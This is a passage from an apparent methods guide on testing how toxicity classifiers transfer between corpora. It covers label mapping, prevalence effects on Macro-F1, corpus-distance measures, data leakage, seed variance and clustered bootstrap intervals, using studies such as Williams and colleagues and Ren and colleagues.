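Performance fell much more when models moved between football and politics than when they moved between men and women. The rows are not perfectly comparable, however, because the test sets for men and women each mix football with politics. Most football tweets are positive, while about half of the tweets to MPs are critical, so a model can score higher on a mixed set by recognising the subject. Williams and colleagues report that pooling all four test sets raised Macro-F1 by 4.7 points on average compared with scoring them separately.

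Models trained on a single group, with 3,000 tweets each, show the same pattern when tested on each group separately. In its best run, the model trained on male MPs scored 0.710 on male MPs, 0.665 on female MPs and 0.536 on male footballers.

Williams and colleagues also compared models that were each trained on 3,000 tweets. A model trained on an equal mix of all four groups scored 0.701 on the full test set, while those trained on a single group scored between 0.612 and 0.676. A team with a fixed labelling budget would therefore have done better to label tweets from all four groups than from one. Using all 12,000 training tweets raised the score only to 0.731.

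They then continued training the single-group models on tweets from a new group, increasing the number of tweets in steps from 50 to 3,000. In almost all cases, performance improved notably after only 125 new tweets, and in all but one it improved little after 500. The models mostly kept their performance on the original group. So a moderation team that finds a large drop may be able to recover much of the lost performance with a few days of labelling, as long as it keeps those tweets out of the test set.

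The comparison between football and politics has a serious confound, because different kinds of annotators labelled the two sets of tweets. Thousands of crowdworkers, more than half of them in Venezuela, labelled the football tweets. They struggled with the task, so for the tweets to MPs the researchers switched to 23 screened annotators, most of them British, from a company that specialises in online safety. Annotator agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 for football and 0.67 for politics. Abuse was also much rarer in football. In the random samples, 3% of tweets to male players and 1% of tweets to female players were abusive, compared with 13% for male MPs and 12% for female MPs. The test set for female footballers has only 43 abusive tweets, yet the abusive class counts for a quarter of its Macro-F1.

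Some of the drop between football and politics may therefore come from the annotators or from prevalence. The comparison between male and female MPs is the least confounded in the study, because both groups' data had the same annotators, dates and collection method.

### Measuring the distance between corpora

A checklist doesn't measure how large each difference is. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that researchers usually test hate speech models on a different dataset without a clear measure of how much it differs from the training data. Two simple measures need only the texts, not toxicity labels.

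One is to train a classifier to tell the corpora apart. If it can't, they are probably similar. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) and its longer successor, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), describe the standard version, called the proxy A-distance:

1. Label every source text 1 and every target text 0, ignoring whether it is toxic.
2. Mix the texts and split them at random into two halves.
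3. Train a simple classifier on one half to predict which corpus a text came from. A common choice is a linear support vector machine, which looks for a straight boundary between the two groups.
4. Measure its error on the other half, and calculate:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error)

A classifier with an error of 50% gives a distance of 0, one with an error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect one gives 2. The two samples should be the same size, because if 90% of the texts came from the news, a classifier that always answered "news" would also have an error of 10%, even if the corpora were identical.

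The classifier will use anything that distinguishes the corpora. Candidates' names would separate news from midterms almost perfectly, even if people insulted each other in the same words. Replacing names and account handles with one neutral placeholder helps. Williams and colleagues used placeholders that indicate whether a tweet is about football or politics, and a classifier could get a nearly perfect score from those alone. The classifier should also use the same inputs as the toxicity model. For Saveski and colleagues' forecasts, those inputs would be features of the reply trees and follower graphs instead of the words.

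The other measure is vocabulary overlap, calculated as Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words that appear in both corpora, divided by the number that appear in either. If one corpus has 10,000 distinct words, the other has 8,000 and they share 6,000, the similarity is 6,000 / 12,000, or 0.5. Larger samples contain more rare words, so here too the samples should be the same size.

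Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between Jaccard similarity and how well each single-group model did on the other three groups. They suggest using such measures to estimate transfer before paying for labels. The result is encouraging, but four groups give only 12 source-target pairs and six distinct similarities. Pairs within football or within politics had both more similar vocabularies and better transfer, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two domains. Williams and colleagues also got 0.7 with Dice similarity, but this adds no real support because Dice can be calculated directly from Jaccard and always ranks pairs in the same order.

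Other language tasks provide more evidence. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures over 130 pairings of source and target, in sentiment analysis and two kinds of word labelling. Measures based on a language model's internal representations predicted drops in performance best, but simple comparisons of word frequencies were also reliable. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) also found that most of its distance measures correlated with performance on the target. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) predicted the size of the drop without any target labels, with an error of about 2% in the best case.

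The main contrary result comes from *UDALM* (2021), which reports no correlation between proxy A-distance and performance on the target. However, it measured the distance inside models trained in different ways, some specifically to make the domains look alike. The result is therefore good evidence that training a model to make two domains look alike doesn't guarantee better transfer, but weaker evidence against using distance to choose between corpora.

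A plausible measure of how corpora differ can fail to predict how well a classifier performs. Razo and Kübler calculated the share of words in test posts that had not appeared in training. That share was higher for the "Trump" posts than for posts on a wider range of topics, yet the classifier did better on the "Trump" posts.

Researchers can also turn items on the checklist into numbers. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained hate speech models on each of 14 languages and tested every model on all of them, which gave 182 pairs of different training and test languages. Transfer scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the grammatical and structural similarity of the languages, 0.35 with the overlap between collection periods, and −0.19 with the difference in the amount of hateful training data.

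These correlations are modest, and the factors are hard to separate. The English, French, German and Spanish data all come from one earlier publication and cover the same years, so similarity, period and source coincide for those four languages. The 182 pairs also reuse the same 14 datasets, so they provide less information than 182 independent tests. Some pairs are clear exceptions to the pattern. For example, a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, compared with 80 for the model trained on Persian, although the languages are unrelated and the collection periods don't overlap.

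Proxy A-distance and Jaccard similarity are the same in both directions, but transfer often isn't. In Williams and colleagues' best runs, the model trained on male footballers scored 0.633 on male MPs, while the model trained on male MPs scored 0.536 on male footballers. Measures computed from the texts alone also have a more basic limitation, which is that they cannot detect concept shift. If two teams of annotators labelled the same tweets under different rules, the distance between the corpora would be zero, but a model trained on one could still do badly on the other.

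## Making the labels and the share of toxic items comparable

Two corpora rarely use the same labels. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), which compares datasets across languages, found at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, including three-class hate scales, yes-or-no offensiveness labels and sets of eight toxicity scores. To test a model trained under one scheme on a corpus that uses another, a researcher has to write a mapping, a rule that turns each original label into a label in a common scheme.

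### Mapping two label schemes onto one

The shared scheme usually has only two labels, toxic and nontoxic, and most problems come from labels that fall between them. In one popular Twitter corpus, 24,783 tweets are labeled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges the hateful and offensive tweets into one class, hate. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) counts only the hateful tweets as hate. It seems to have dropped the merely offensive ones, because only 5,451 tweets remain in its version.

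If the classes are merged, the test can't show whether a model confuses insults with hate speech. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* also warns that merging may inflate apparent recall on corpora that already had a broader positive class. Dropping the middle class removes many borderline cases, which probably makes the test easier than real moderation.

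The mapping also sets the prevalence. Two well-known corpora show how much. OLID is a collection of 14,100 English tweets labelled as offensive or not, with further labels for whom the offence targets. MLMA, which Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, built from tweets in English, French and Arabic, labels the type of hostility. Ren and colleagues and Antypas and Camacho-Collados each mapped both corpora onto two classes:

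| | Ren and colleagues | Antypas and Camacho-Collados |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class | Offensive | Hate |
| OLID tweets that count | All offensive tweets | Offensive tweets aimed at a group |
| Positive share of OLID | 33% in training, 28% in the test set | 8% |
| MLMA tweets that count | All except those labelled only "normal" | All that they kept |
| Positive share of English MLMA | 88% | 100% |

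The word "only" in the MLMA rule has a large effect on the offensive share. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and a tweet could end up with several labels. Ousidhoum and colleagues' counts imply that about 660 English tweets were labelled only "normal", while about 700 were labelled both "normal" and something hostile. Ren and colleagues treated those 700 as offensive. Treating them as not offensive would have lowered the offensive share from 88% to 76%. Neither choice is obviously right, especially as the workers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for English).

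*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* describes label mapping as "a documented judgment, not a measurement", and its procedure is worth copying. It keeps every original label next to the mapped one, so readers who disagree can redo the mapping, and it flags any label that spans two categories. A tester can also run the transfer test under each reasonable mapping. If the drop in performance changes a lot between mappings, it depends partly on which one is used.

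### Checking the mapping by relabelling

A mapping only matches the names of labels. To find out whether annotators applied them alike, the moderation team from the earlier example could relabel a sample of each corpus:

1. Draw a random sample from each corpus, with enough texts from every original label.
2. Shuffle the samples together and hide which corpus each text came from.
3. Have the same people label all the texts under one guideline, with at least three people per text.
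4. For each original label in each corpus, calculate the share of texts that the new annotators call toxic.

If the new annotators call 85% of the "toxic" news comments toxic, but only 50% of the "offensive" election comments, the two labels don't mean the same thing, and part of any drop in performance would be concept shift. Sampling from both corpora is essential because new annotators will disagree with any set of old labels to some extent, and it is the difference between the corpora that indicates whether their labels match.

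*Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. The study used tweets labelled for hate speech and for offensiveness, Facebook posts labelled for aggression, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. American crowdworkers relabelled batches of 200 texts under one of five definitions. The researchers also trained classifiers on the original labels of other texts from the same corpora, and scored each classifier against the original and new labels.

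A classifier trained on offensive tweets had an accuracy of 0.63 on the Facebook posts with their original labels, but 0.83 after annotators relabelled the posts for toxicity. The classifier and the source of the posts were the same, so most of the difference must come from the labels.

Using the same definition as the original annotators didn't guarantee the same labels, either. The classifier trained on hate speech tweets scored 0.82 on its own corpus, but only 0.64 after new annotators relabelled the tweets using the definition of hate speech from the paper that introduced the corpus. The samples were small and the new annotators often disagreed, so the figures are rough, but a fall of 18 points is hard to attribute to chance. Relabelling with low agreement can show that the old and new labels don't match, even if the new labels aren't reliable enough to replace the old ones.

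### Using one automatic labeller for both corpora

Using the same automatic labeller on both datasets removes the need for a mapping. Saveski and colleagues labelled both the news and the midterms conversations with Perspective. Its score depends only on the text, so identical tweets get identical labels in both datasets. This holds the definition of toxicity fixed but hides concept shift. If a tweet would offend a newspaper's readers but not a candidate's followers, the labels won't reflect that difference.

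A shared labeller can also make the same errors in both corpora. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model trained on such labels could learn this mistake and be marked correct for repeating it on the target. The drop would be small, even though people reading the flagged tweets would find the model wrong on both corpora. The paper describes this circularity as widespread in research that used Perspective for both training labels and evaluation.

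It would be convenient if a shared labeller at least had the same error rates everywhere, but it may not. For Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, one language model (GPT-5.4-mini) labelled posts from two groups of Reddit communities: those devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and general ones about AI. Beforehand, three researchers had labelled a random sample from each group, and the team had chosen this model because it agreed with them best under the same definition of toxicity. The paper's counts give the following comparison:

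| | Communities devoted to the conflict | General AI communities |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 382 | 384 |
| Toxic according to the researchers | 105 | 7 |
| Flagged by the model | 108 | 12 |
| Flagged and toxic | 83 | 5 |
| Recall | 79% | 71% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 2% |
| Precision | 77% | 42% |

In the devoted communities, the number of toxic posts the model missed was close to the number of posts it wrongly flagged. In the general communities, more than half of the posts it flagged were not toxic. The label "toxic" was therefore much less reliable in the general communities, even though the same model and definition were used for both.

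With a sample like this, a researcher can estimate the true prevalence from the flagged share. Zhang and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The model flagged 4.4% of all posts in the general communities, and the formula lowers this to about 3.7%. In the devoted communities, the estimate stays at about 30%. Each corpus needs its own error rates, because the pooled false-positive rate of 4.9% would give the general communities a negative share of toxic posts. A recall calculated from only seven toxic posts could easily be far off, so a sample of 384 is too small for a corpus in which they are this rare. Checking several hundred more flagged posts would improve the estimate of precision, but a good estimate of recall would also require checking many more posts that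 the model had not flagged.

### The end of Perspective

A company can change or withdraw an automatic labeller. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. From January 2027, nobody will be able to label a third corpus with Perspective and add it to Saveski and colleagues' comparison.

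It may be impossible to confirm that two corpora were labelled with the same version of Perspective, because Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a large collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. If a team labelled its source corpus before such an update and its target corpus afterwards, the labels would contain a concept shift caused entirely by the tool. The team should score both corpora with the same version at about the same time, and store the raw scores with the date and the threshold.

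Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others can check some older results. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or models with downloadable weights and a fixed version. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't meet that standard if researchers call it as "omni-moderation-latest", because OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

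### Two labellers and one election

Two 2026 studies used different tools to label posts from the same public collection about the 2024 US election on X, formerly Twitter. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* used OpenAI's moderation model, specified by its "latest" name. *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) used Perspective.

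| | OpenAI's moderation model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 726,566 | 261,501 |
| Period in 2024 | October 21 to November 24 | May to November |
| Replies | Left out | 2.4 million, analysed separately |
| Political leaning labelled by | Llama 3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Measure of toxicity | Share of posts flagged | Median score, with no threshold |
| Right-leaning or Republican posts | 21.4% | 0.144 |
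| Left-leaning or Democratic posts | 18.9% | 0.129 |

Both studies found slightly more toxicity on the right. The sizes look impossible to compare, since one is a percentage and the other a score, but there is a way to put them on one scale. Singh and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.014. This is the chance that a random Republican post scores higher than a random Democratic one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For a yes-or-no label, the same quantity is just the difference between the two shares, which is 0.025 for the OpenAI labels. Both differences are tiny. (In terms of AUC, a delta of 0.014 is 0.507, hardly better than a coin toss at telling the two groups apart.)

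This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the labellers are interchangeable. The studies cover different posts and periods, and used different models to decide which posts were left or right. The labellers also measure different things. The OpenAI model flags a post if it falls into any of several categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, whereas Perspective estimates whether a comment is rude enough to drive people away. The OpenAI model flagged 57.8% of posts about violent crime, and *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* suggests that many of these posts may only describe violence. The OpenAI model could therefore flag a news report about a shooting that Perspective would rate as civil.

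The choice of posts mattered more than the choice of labeller. When Singh and colleagues looked at replies instead of original posts, the order reversed, and Democratic posts drew more toxic replies (a median of 0.199, against 0.178 for Republican posts). Comparing the labellers directly would require both sets of scores for the same posts, and human labels for a sample of the posts where the labellers disagreed.

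### A large drop, and how much of it is prevalence

Ren and colleagues tested a model on a dataset that matched its training data in neither labels nor share of toxic items. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a small language model that covers about 100 languages, on OLID, then tested it on half of MLMA without further training. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on the OLID test set, but 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, 0.366 on the French and 0.254 on the Arabic.

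Ren and colleagues call the fall of 0.364 between OLID and English MLMA the dataset effect, because both datasets are in English. They subtract it from the falls in French and Arabic, and attribute the remaining 0.065 and 0.177 to language. They conclude that the dataset effect dominates and comes mainly from different annotation standards, since OLID emphasises direct insults while much of MLMA is indirect hostility without swearing. The MLMA counts support this description, as annotators judged 89% of the hostile English tweets to be indirect.

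But the dataset effect also includes the change in the share of offensive items. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), which describes the competition that used OLID, reports 240 offensive tweets and 620 others in the test set, so 27.9% are offensive. In the English half of MLMA used for testing, 88.2% are offensive. Ren and colleagues do not calculate how this difference affects the score, but it can be calculated from their figures.

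They report that the model found 67.9% of the offensive tweets in OLID. Given the Macro-F1 of 0.795, it must also have flagged about 10% of the others. Now keep those two error rates exactly as they are and change only the share of offensive tweets:

| | OLID test set | Same error rates at MLMA's prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive share | 27.9% | 88.2% |
| Recall | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
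| F1, offensive | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| F1, not offensive | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.795 | 0.611 |

In every 1,000 MLMA tweets, the model would wrongly label 283 offensive tweets as non-offensive and correctly label only 106 as non-offensive. This would sharply lower the F1 for the non-offensive class, because most tweets given that label would be offensive. Macro-F1 would fall by 0.184, about half of the reported 0.364, without the model being any worse at recognising either kind of tweet.

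The other half does reflect a change in error rates, but Macro-F1 alone isn't enough to identify the change. A recall of 41% with a false-positive rate of 10% would give a score of about 0.43, and so would a recall of 50% with a false-positive rate of 42%. In the first case, the model flags too few items, and a lower threshold might restore its performance. In the second, it barely separates the classes. Ren and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for OLID but not for MLMA, so readers can't determine from the paper how the error rates changed.

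The same calculation weakens their conclusion about language. Offensive tweets make up 79.6% of the French test data and 72.7% of the Arabic, both closer to OLID's share than the English figure is. With unchanged error rates, the model would have scored about 0.68 on French and 0.72 on Arabic. Its actual scores were 0.32 and 0.47 lower, compared with 0.18 lower for English. By this rough estimate, moving from English to Arabic lowered the score more than moving from OLID to English MLMA, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found. This difference isn't purely linguistic either, since most of the hostile tweets in French and Arabic were direct, unlike those in English.

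### What additional training recovered

Ren and colleagues then tried to repair the model. In one experiment, they continued training it on 50, 200 or 500 tweets from one MLMA language. In another, they combined all of the MLMA data not reserved for testing with some or all of the OLID training data in three ways. Direct concatenation merges the data. Language-balanced sampling draws more often on the languages with less data. Two-stage replay starts from the OLID model and trains it on MLMA, mixing in OLID tweets equal to 30% of the MLMA data to help preserve its performance on the original task.

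The last row gives the score for always guessing the more common class, calculated from the class shares. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) reports the same baseline of 0.42 for OLID.

| Macro-F1 | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
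| 500 tweets from the test language | 0.435 to 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Direct concatenation | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Language-balanced sampling | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| Two-stage replay | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| Always guessing the common class | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Before additional training, the model scored below the constant guess in all three MLMA languages, so it could improve somewhat without learning to tell offensive tweets from inoffensive ones. In Arabic, a model that called everything offensive would have gained 0.17. In English, the best result is only 0.07 above the constant guess. When Ren and colleagues skipped the OLID training and fine-tuned the original multilingual BERT on only 50 or 200 English tweets, it repeatedly ended up calling everything offensive.

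Training on 500 tweets alone badly damaged performance on OLID. After training on English MLMA, the three repetitions scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248 on OLID. The joint methods lowered the OLID score by only 0.032 to 0.041, although two-stage replay cut recall on OLID's offensive tweets from 67.9% to 50.0%. Williams and colleagues saw little forgetting when they adapted models to new groups of politicians and footballers, but they had labelled all their tweets under one scheme. A team that adapts a model to labels with a different meaning should keep some of the old data in the training data and retest the model on the source dataset.

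Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance in the target language, not linguistic distance, is the dominant factor in transfer, because the gains were smallest in English and largest in Arabic. Three languages are few for such a claim, and the scores before training were in the opposite order. The scores after training are in the order that Macro-F1 would give even if the model had the same error rates in every language. Class balance may well affect learning, but these scores can't separate that effect from its effect on the metric.

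### Removing prevalence from the comparison

The simplest fix is to resample the target test set until it has the same share of toxic items as the source. The English MLMA test data has about 2,790 tweets, of which roughly 330 are not offensive. To match OLID's test set, a researcher could keep those 330 and draw 128 of the offensive tweets at random, repeating the draw many times and averaging the scores. Weighting produces the same share without discarding data, with each offensive tweet counted 0.32 times and each non-offensive tweet 6.1 times.

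However, estimates for the rare class are still uncertain after weighting. With 330 non-offensive tweets, a false-positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Weighting also doesn't remove differences between the datasets within a class. Ousidhoum and colleagues searched for slurs, demeaning phrases and heated topics, so the "normal" tweets they found are probably harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary ones. Resampling would rightly leave in any extra false positives among them.

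AUC avoids the problem without resampling, but it requires the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions, so testers should save those scores.

Testers should report at least the recall and false-positive rate for each corpus, along with the number of toxic and nontoxic items. For Ren and colleagues' model, these two rates for each language would have shown whether the model was too cautious or close to guessing. A moderation team could also use the rates to recalculate precision, F1 or Macro-F1 for the share of toxic comments on its own site.

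## Running the test in both directions

Once the labels are comparable, the moderation team can start training. It needs two models, one trained on news comments and one on election comments, and it tests each of them on both corpora. The four scores form a train–test grid, with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus. The order of the steps matters, because it keeps the test data from influencing earlier decisions:

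1. Split each corpus into training, validation and test sets, keeping every conversation whole.
2. Look for users and near-duplicate texts that appear in both a training set and a test set, including across corpora.
3. Cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller one.
4. Write down the metric, the rule for choosing the model's settings and the rule for choosing its threshold.
5. Train each model several times with different random seeds, using only validation data from its own corpus to choose settings.
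6. Run every model on both test sets, and save its score for each comment.
7. Calculate the reference scores on the same test sets.
8. Calculate intervals by resampling whole conversations.

### Keeping the test data separate

Replies in a conversation share a topic and often repeat each other's words, so a model that trained on half of a conversation has an unfair advantage on the other half. Users are harder to separate, because the same person posts in many conversations. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, measured how much this matters. They trained a hate speech classifier on three Twitter corpora, splitting each one first by tweet and then by user, so that nobody had tweets in both the training and test data. These are the Macro-F1 scores:

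| Corpus | Split by tweet | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's corpus | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| Corpus of hateful, offensive and other tweets | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Combination of the two, with a limit on tweets per user | 82.0 | 75.7 |

In the first corpus, where a few accounts wrote most of the abuse, splitting the data by user cut the classifier's recall on sexist tweets from 65.6% to 33.2%. (Nearly all of the racist tweets were no longer on Twitter.) Separating users made little difference in the second corpus. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports a drop of only about 0.7 points for a model that detects anxiety.

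Users who appear in both the training and test sets of the source corpus make the drop look too large, because they raise the in-domain score. If the first classifier had scored 61 on another corpus, splitting the source corpus by tweet would show a drop of 19 points, and splitting it by user would show none. Users who appear in both corpora make the drop look too small, because they raise the score on the target corpus.

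It is often impossible to keep each user's comments entirely in the training data or the test data without breaking up conversations. The team can instead split by conversation and score only the test comments from users who don't appear in the training data, keeping the other comments as context. This overrepresents people who rarely comment, so the team should also report the score for returning users. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that learning people's habits isn't necessarily overfitting if the classifier will only be used on those same people. A news site with many regulars falls between that case and one where every user is new.

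Splitting by time means training on conversations that ended before a certain date and testing on ones that began after it. Using the same date for both corpora prevents a difference in age between them from causing part of the drop in performance.

Near-duplicates are most likely when two corpora were collected with similar search terms. Antypas and Camacho-Collados removed links and mentions, reduced words to their dictionary forms and dropped tweets that then matched. For longer texts, a search for exact copies may miss lightly edited ones. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained a model to assign French news articles to sections and tested it on outlets not in the training data. None of the 2,100 test articles was an exact copy of a training article, but 16 shared more than half of their five-word sequences with one. Very short comments need a different rule. Thousands of people write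 "what an idiot" independently, and removing every copy would make the test harder than real moderation.

The same conversation could be in both corpora. A tweet that mentioned both Fox News and a candidate would have met Saveski and colleagues' collection rule for each. They don't say whether they checked for this. They probably didn't check for shared users, because their total of 4.4 million users is the sum of the 2.4 million and 2 million in the two corpora. Overlap is less of a risk for their models than for a text classifier, because the models receive neither the words nor the account names.

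Data can also leak during preparation. Yin and Zubiaga describe two influential hate speech studies with this problem. In one, the researchers extracted features from the training and test data together. In the other, they duplicated examples of the rare class before cross-validation, so copies of the same tweet could be in both the training and test data. The team should split the data first and calculate everything else from the training set alone, including vocabularies and any medians that define the labels.

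### Training and tuning

If one model has more training data, the grid's results mix the effect of the corpus with the effect of its size. Training on 80% of Saveski and colleagues' reply pairs would mean about 77,200 pairs for news and 40,100 for the midterms. A rerun could train the news model on 40,100 randomly drawn pairs, ideally repeating the draw several times. Training on all the available training data is still worthwhile as a second experiment, because a team would use that model in practice. Training sets of equal size can still contain different numbers of toxic examples, so the team should report both the size and the number of toxic examples.

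The target's test data must not influence the choice of settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training rounds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings on the target "oracle" selection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They studied images and, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), found that most of the reported gains on one benchmark of coloured digits disappeared without access to the test environment.

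The usual alternative is to choose the settings that do best on held-out source data. A more elaborate rule favours settings that work evenly across different parts of the source, for example by training on four news outlets and validating on the fifth. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested such a rule on image classifiers. From 64 combinations of settings, the rule kept the 16 that scored best on ordinary validation data, then chose the one with the best balance of high and even scores on left-out source domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before running it on two new datasets with 14 target domains. It did better than ordinary validation on five targets and worse on nine. On average it was 0.1 percentage points better, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0. Toxicity could be different, but ordinary validation seems a reasonable default.

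The team also needs a rule for choosing each model's threshold. For instance, it could choose the threshold with the highest Macro-F1 on the validation set of that model's source dataset, then use it unchanged on both test sets. If the team also wants to know how much a new threshold would help on the target dataset, it should choose that threshold on target comments outside the test set and report the resulting score separately.

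Models that differ only in their random seed can score almost the same on the source but quite differently on the target. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) reports that, across four seeds, the standard deviation of Macro-F1 was between 0.002 and 0.005 in-domain but as high as 0.024 on other datasets. Across five seeds, Sobhy's model scored from 0.786 to 0.816 on new outlets, and its scores varied much less on familiar ones.

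The team should report the mean and standard deviation over all its seeds, not just the best run. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs did substantially better than a single run could be expected to. With a standard deviation of 0.024 and normally distributed scores, the best of ten runs would on average be about 0.037 above the mean, which is enough to hide a moderate drop. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new splits, candidate settings and seeds.

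### Reference scores

A score of 0.70 on the election comments means little without something to compare it with. The most useful comparison, already in the grid, is the score of the model trained on election comments, which shows what the same method achieves with labels from the target dataset.

Training a model on both corpora shows whether the team needs two models or could use one. This model should have as much training data as each single-corpus model, half from each corpus. Antypas and Camacho-Collados made a similar comparison using the language model BERTweet and a dozen hate speech test sets. Training on about 5,300 tweets from the best single corpus gave an average Macro-F1 of 58.3, while the same number drawn from all the corpora gave 68.6. Using all 58,213 training tweets raised the average only to 70.1. The smaller mixed sample also had equal numbers of hateful and other tweets,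 so the variety of sources may not explain all of its improvement over the single corpus.

The majority-class guess gives every comment the more common label. The single-corpus BERTweet model scored 13.3 on a set of tweets about East Asian prejudice, where labeling everything hateful would have scored 49. Antypas and Camacho-Collados used "all hateful" as their baseline on every corpus, but this baseline is far too easy to beat where hate is rare. It scores 8 on their version of OLID, where labeling nothing hateful would score about 48. *ToxSyn-PT* warns that Macro-F1 can mask a complete failure to find toxic texts, and comparing a model's score with the majority guess makes such a failure easier to spot.

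A keyword list flags any comment that contains one of its insults or slurs. If the model does no better than the list on the target, whatever else it learned from the source was of little use there. The team should write the list without looking at the target's test comments. If the collectors used keywords to find the comments, the list's score will be misleading, since many harmless comments in the corpus will also contain those words.

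Human agreement on the target shows how consistent its labels are. In Sobhy's study, the model found only 51.7% of the articles in the economy section of the new outlets, but a person who classified 40 of the same articles without seeing the labels agreed with them only 55% of the time. For toxicity, the team can ask one more annotator to label a sample of the target's test set, and score that person against the existing labels in the same way as the model. The existing labels must not include that annotator's votes. The annotator's score isn't a strict upper limit for the model, because a model can sometimes predict the majority's opinion better than one person can.

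### An interval for the drop

Another sample of conversations would have produced a slightly different drop. The bootstrap estimates how different by drawing new samples from the test data:

1. Draw conversations at random from the source test set until there are as many as in the original, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the comments in each.
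2. Do the same with the target test set.
3. Calculate the model's score on each new set and subtract the second from the first.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the drops, and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

To measure the gap between the transferred model and the target-trained model, evaluators should score both on the same resampled conversations. A difficult conversation tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions.

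Drawing single comments instead of conversations would make the interval too narrow. Suppose the model doesn't recognise a candidate's insulting nickname, and forty people use it in one thread. Those are forty errors with a single cause, but the bootstrap would treat them as forty independent pieces of evidence. The usual approximation for the effect on the variance is

variance with clusters / variance without = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

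where B is the number of comments per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two comments from the same conversation. Saveski and colleagues' news conversations had 64 tweets on average. For a model that labels single tweets, a ρ of only 0.05 would make the variance about four times as large and the interval twice as wide.

Anglin simulated between 5 and 50 people who had each written about 30 texts. Intervals that ignored the clustering of texts by writer contained the true score only about 65% of the time instead of 95%. The size of the effect varies a lot in practice. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models' research proposals, allowing for clusters made intervals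 11% to 27% wider.

Data can also be clustered by user. Saveski and colleagues drew at most one pair of replies from each conversation, so resampling conversations in that task would be the same as resampling pairs, but a prolific user could still appear in many pairs. A tester can run the bootstrap once by conversation and once by user, and report the wider interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can resample whole clusters.

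With few clusters, even this interval is too narrow. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, resampling whole people gave less than 90% coverage when there were fewer than 20 people. It helped to also resample the texts within each chosen person and to add one made-up person with two texts, one classified correctly and one incorrectly. It is better to plan for many clusters from the start, so a team with a fixed labelling budget should label a few comments from each of many conversations. For a score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates that 400 texts give a margin of 0.043 with 10 texts per person, but 0.093 with 50.

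### An invented example

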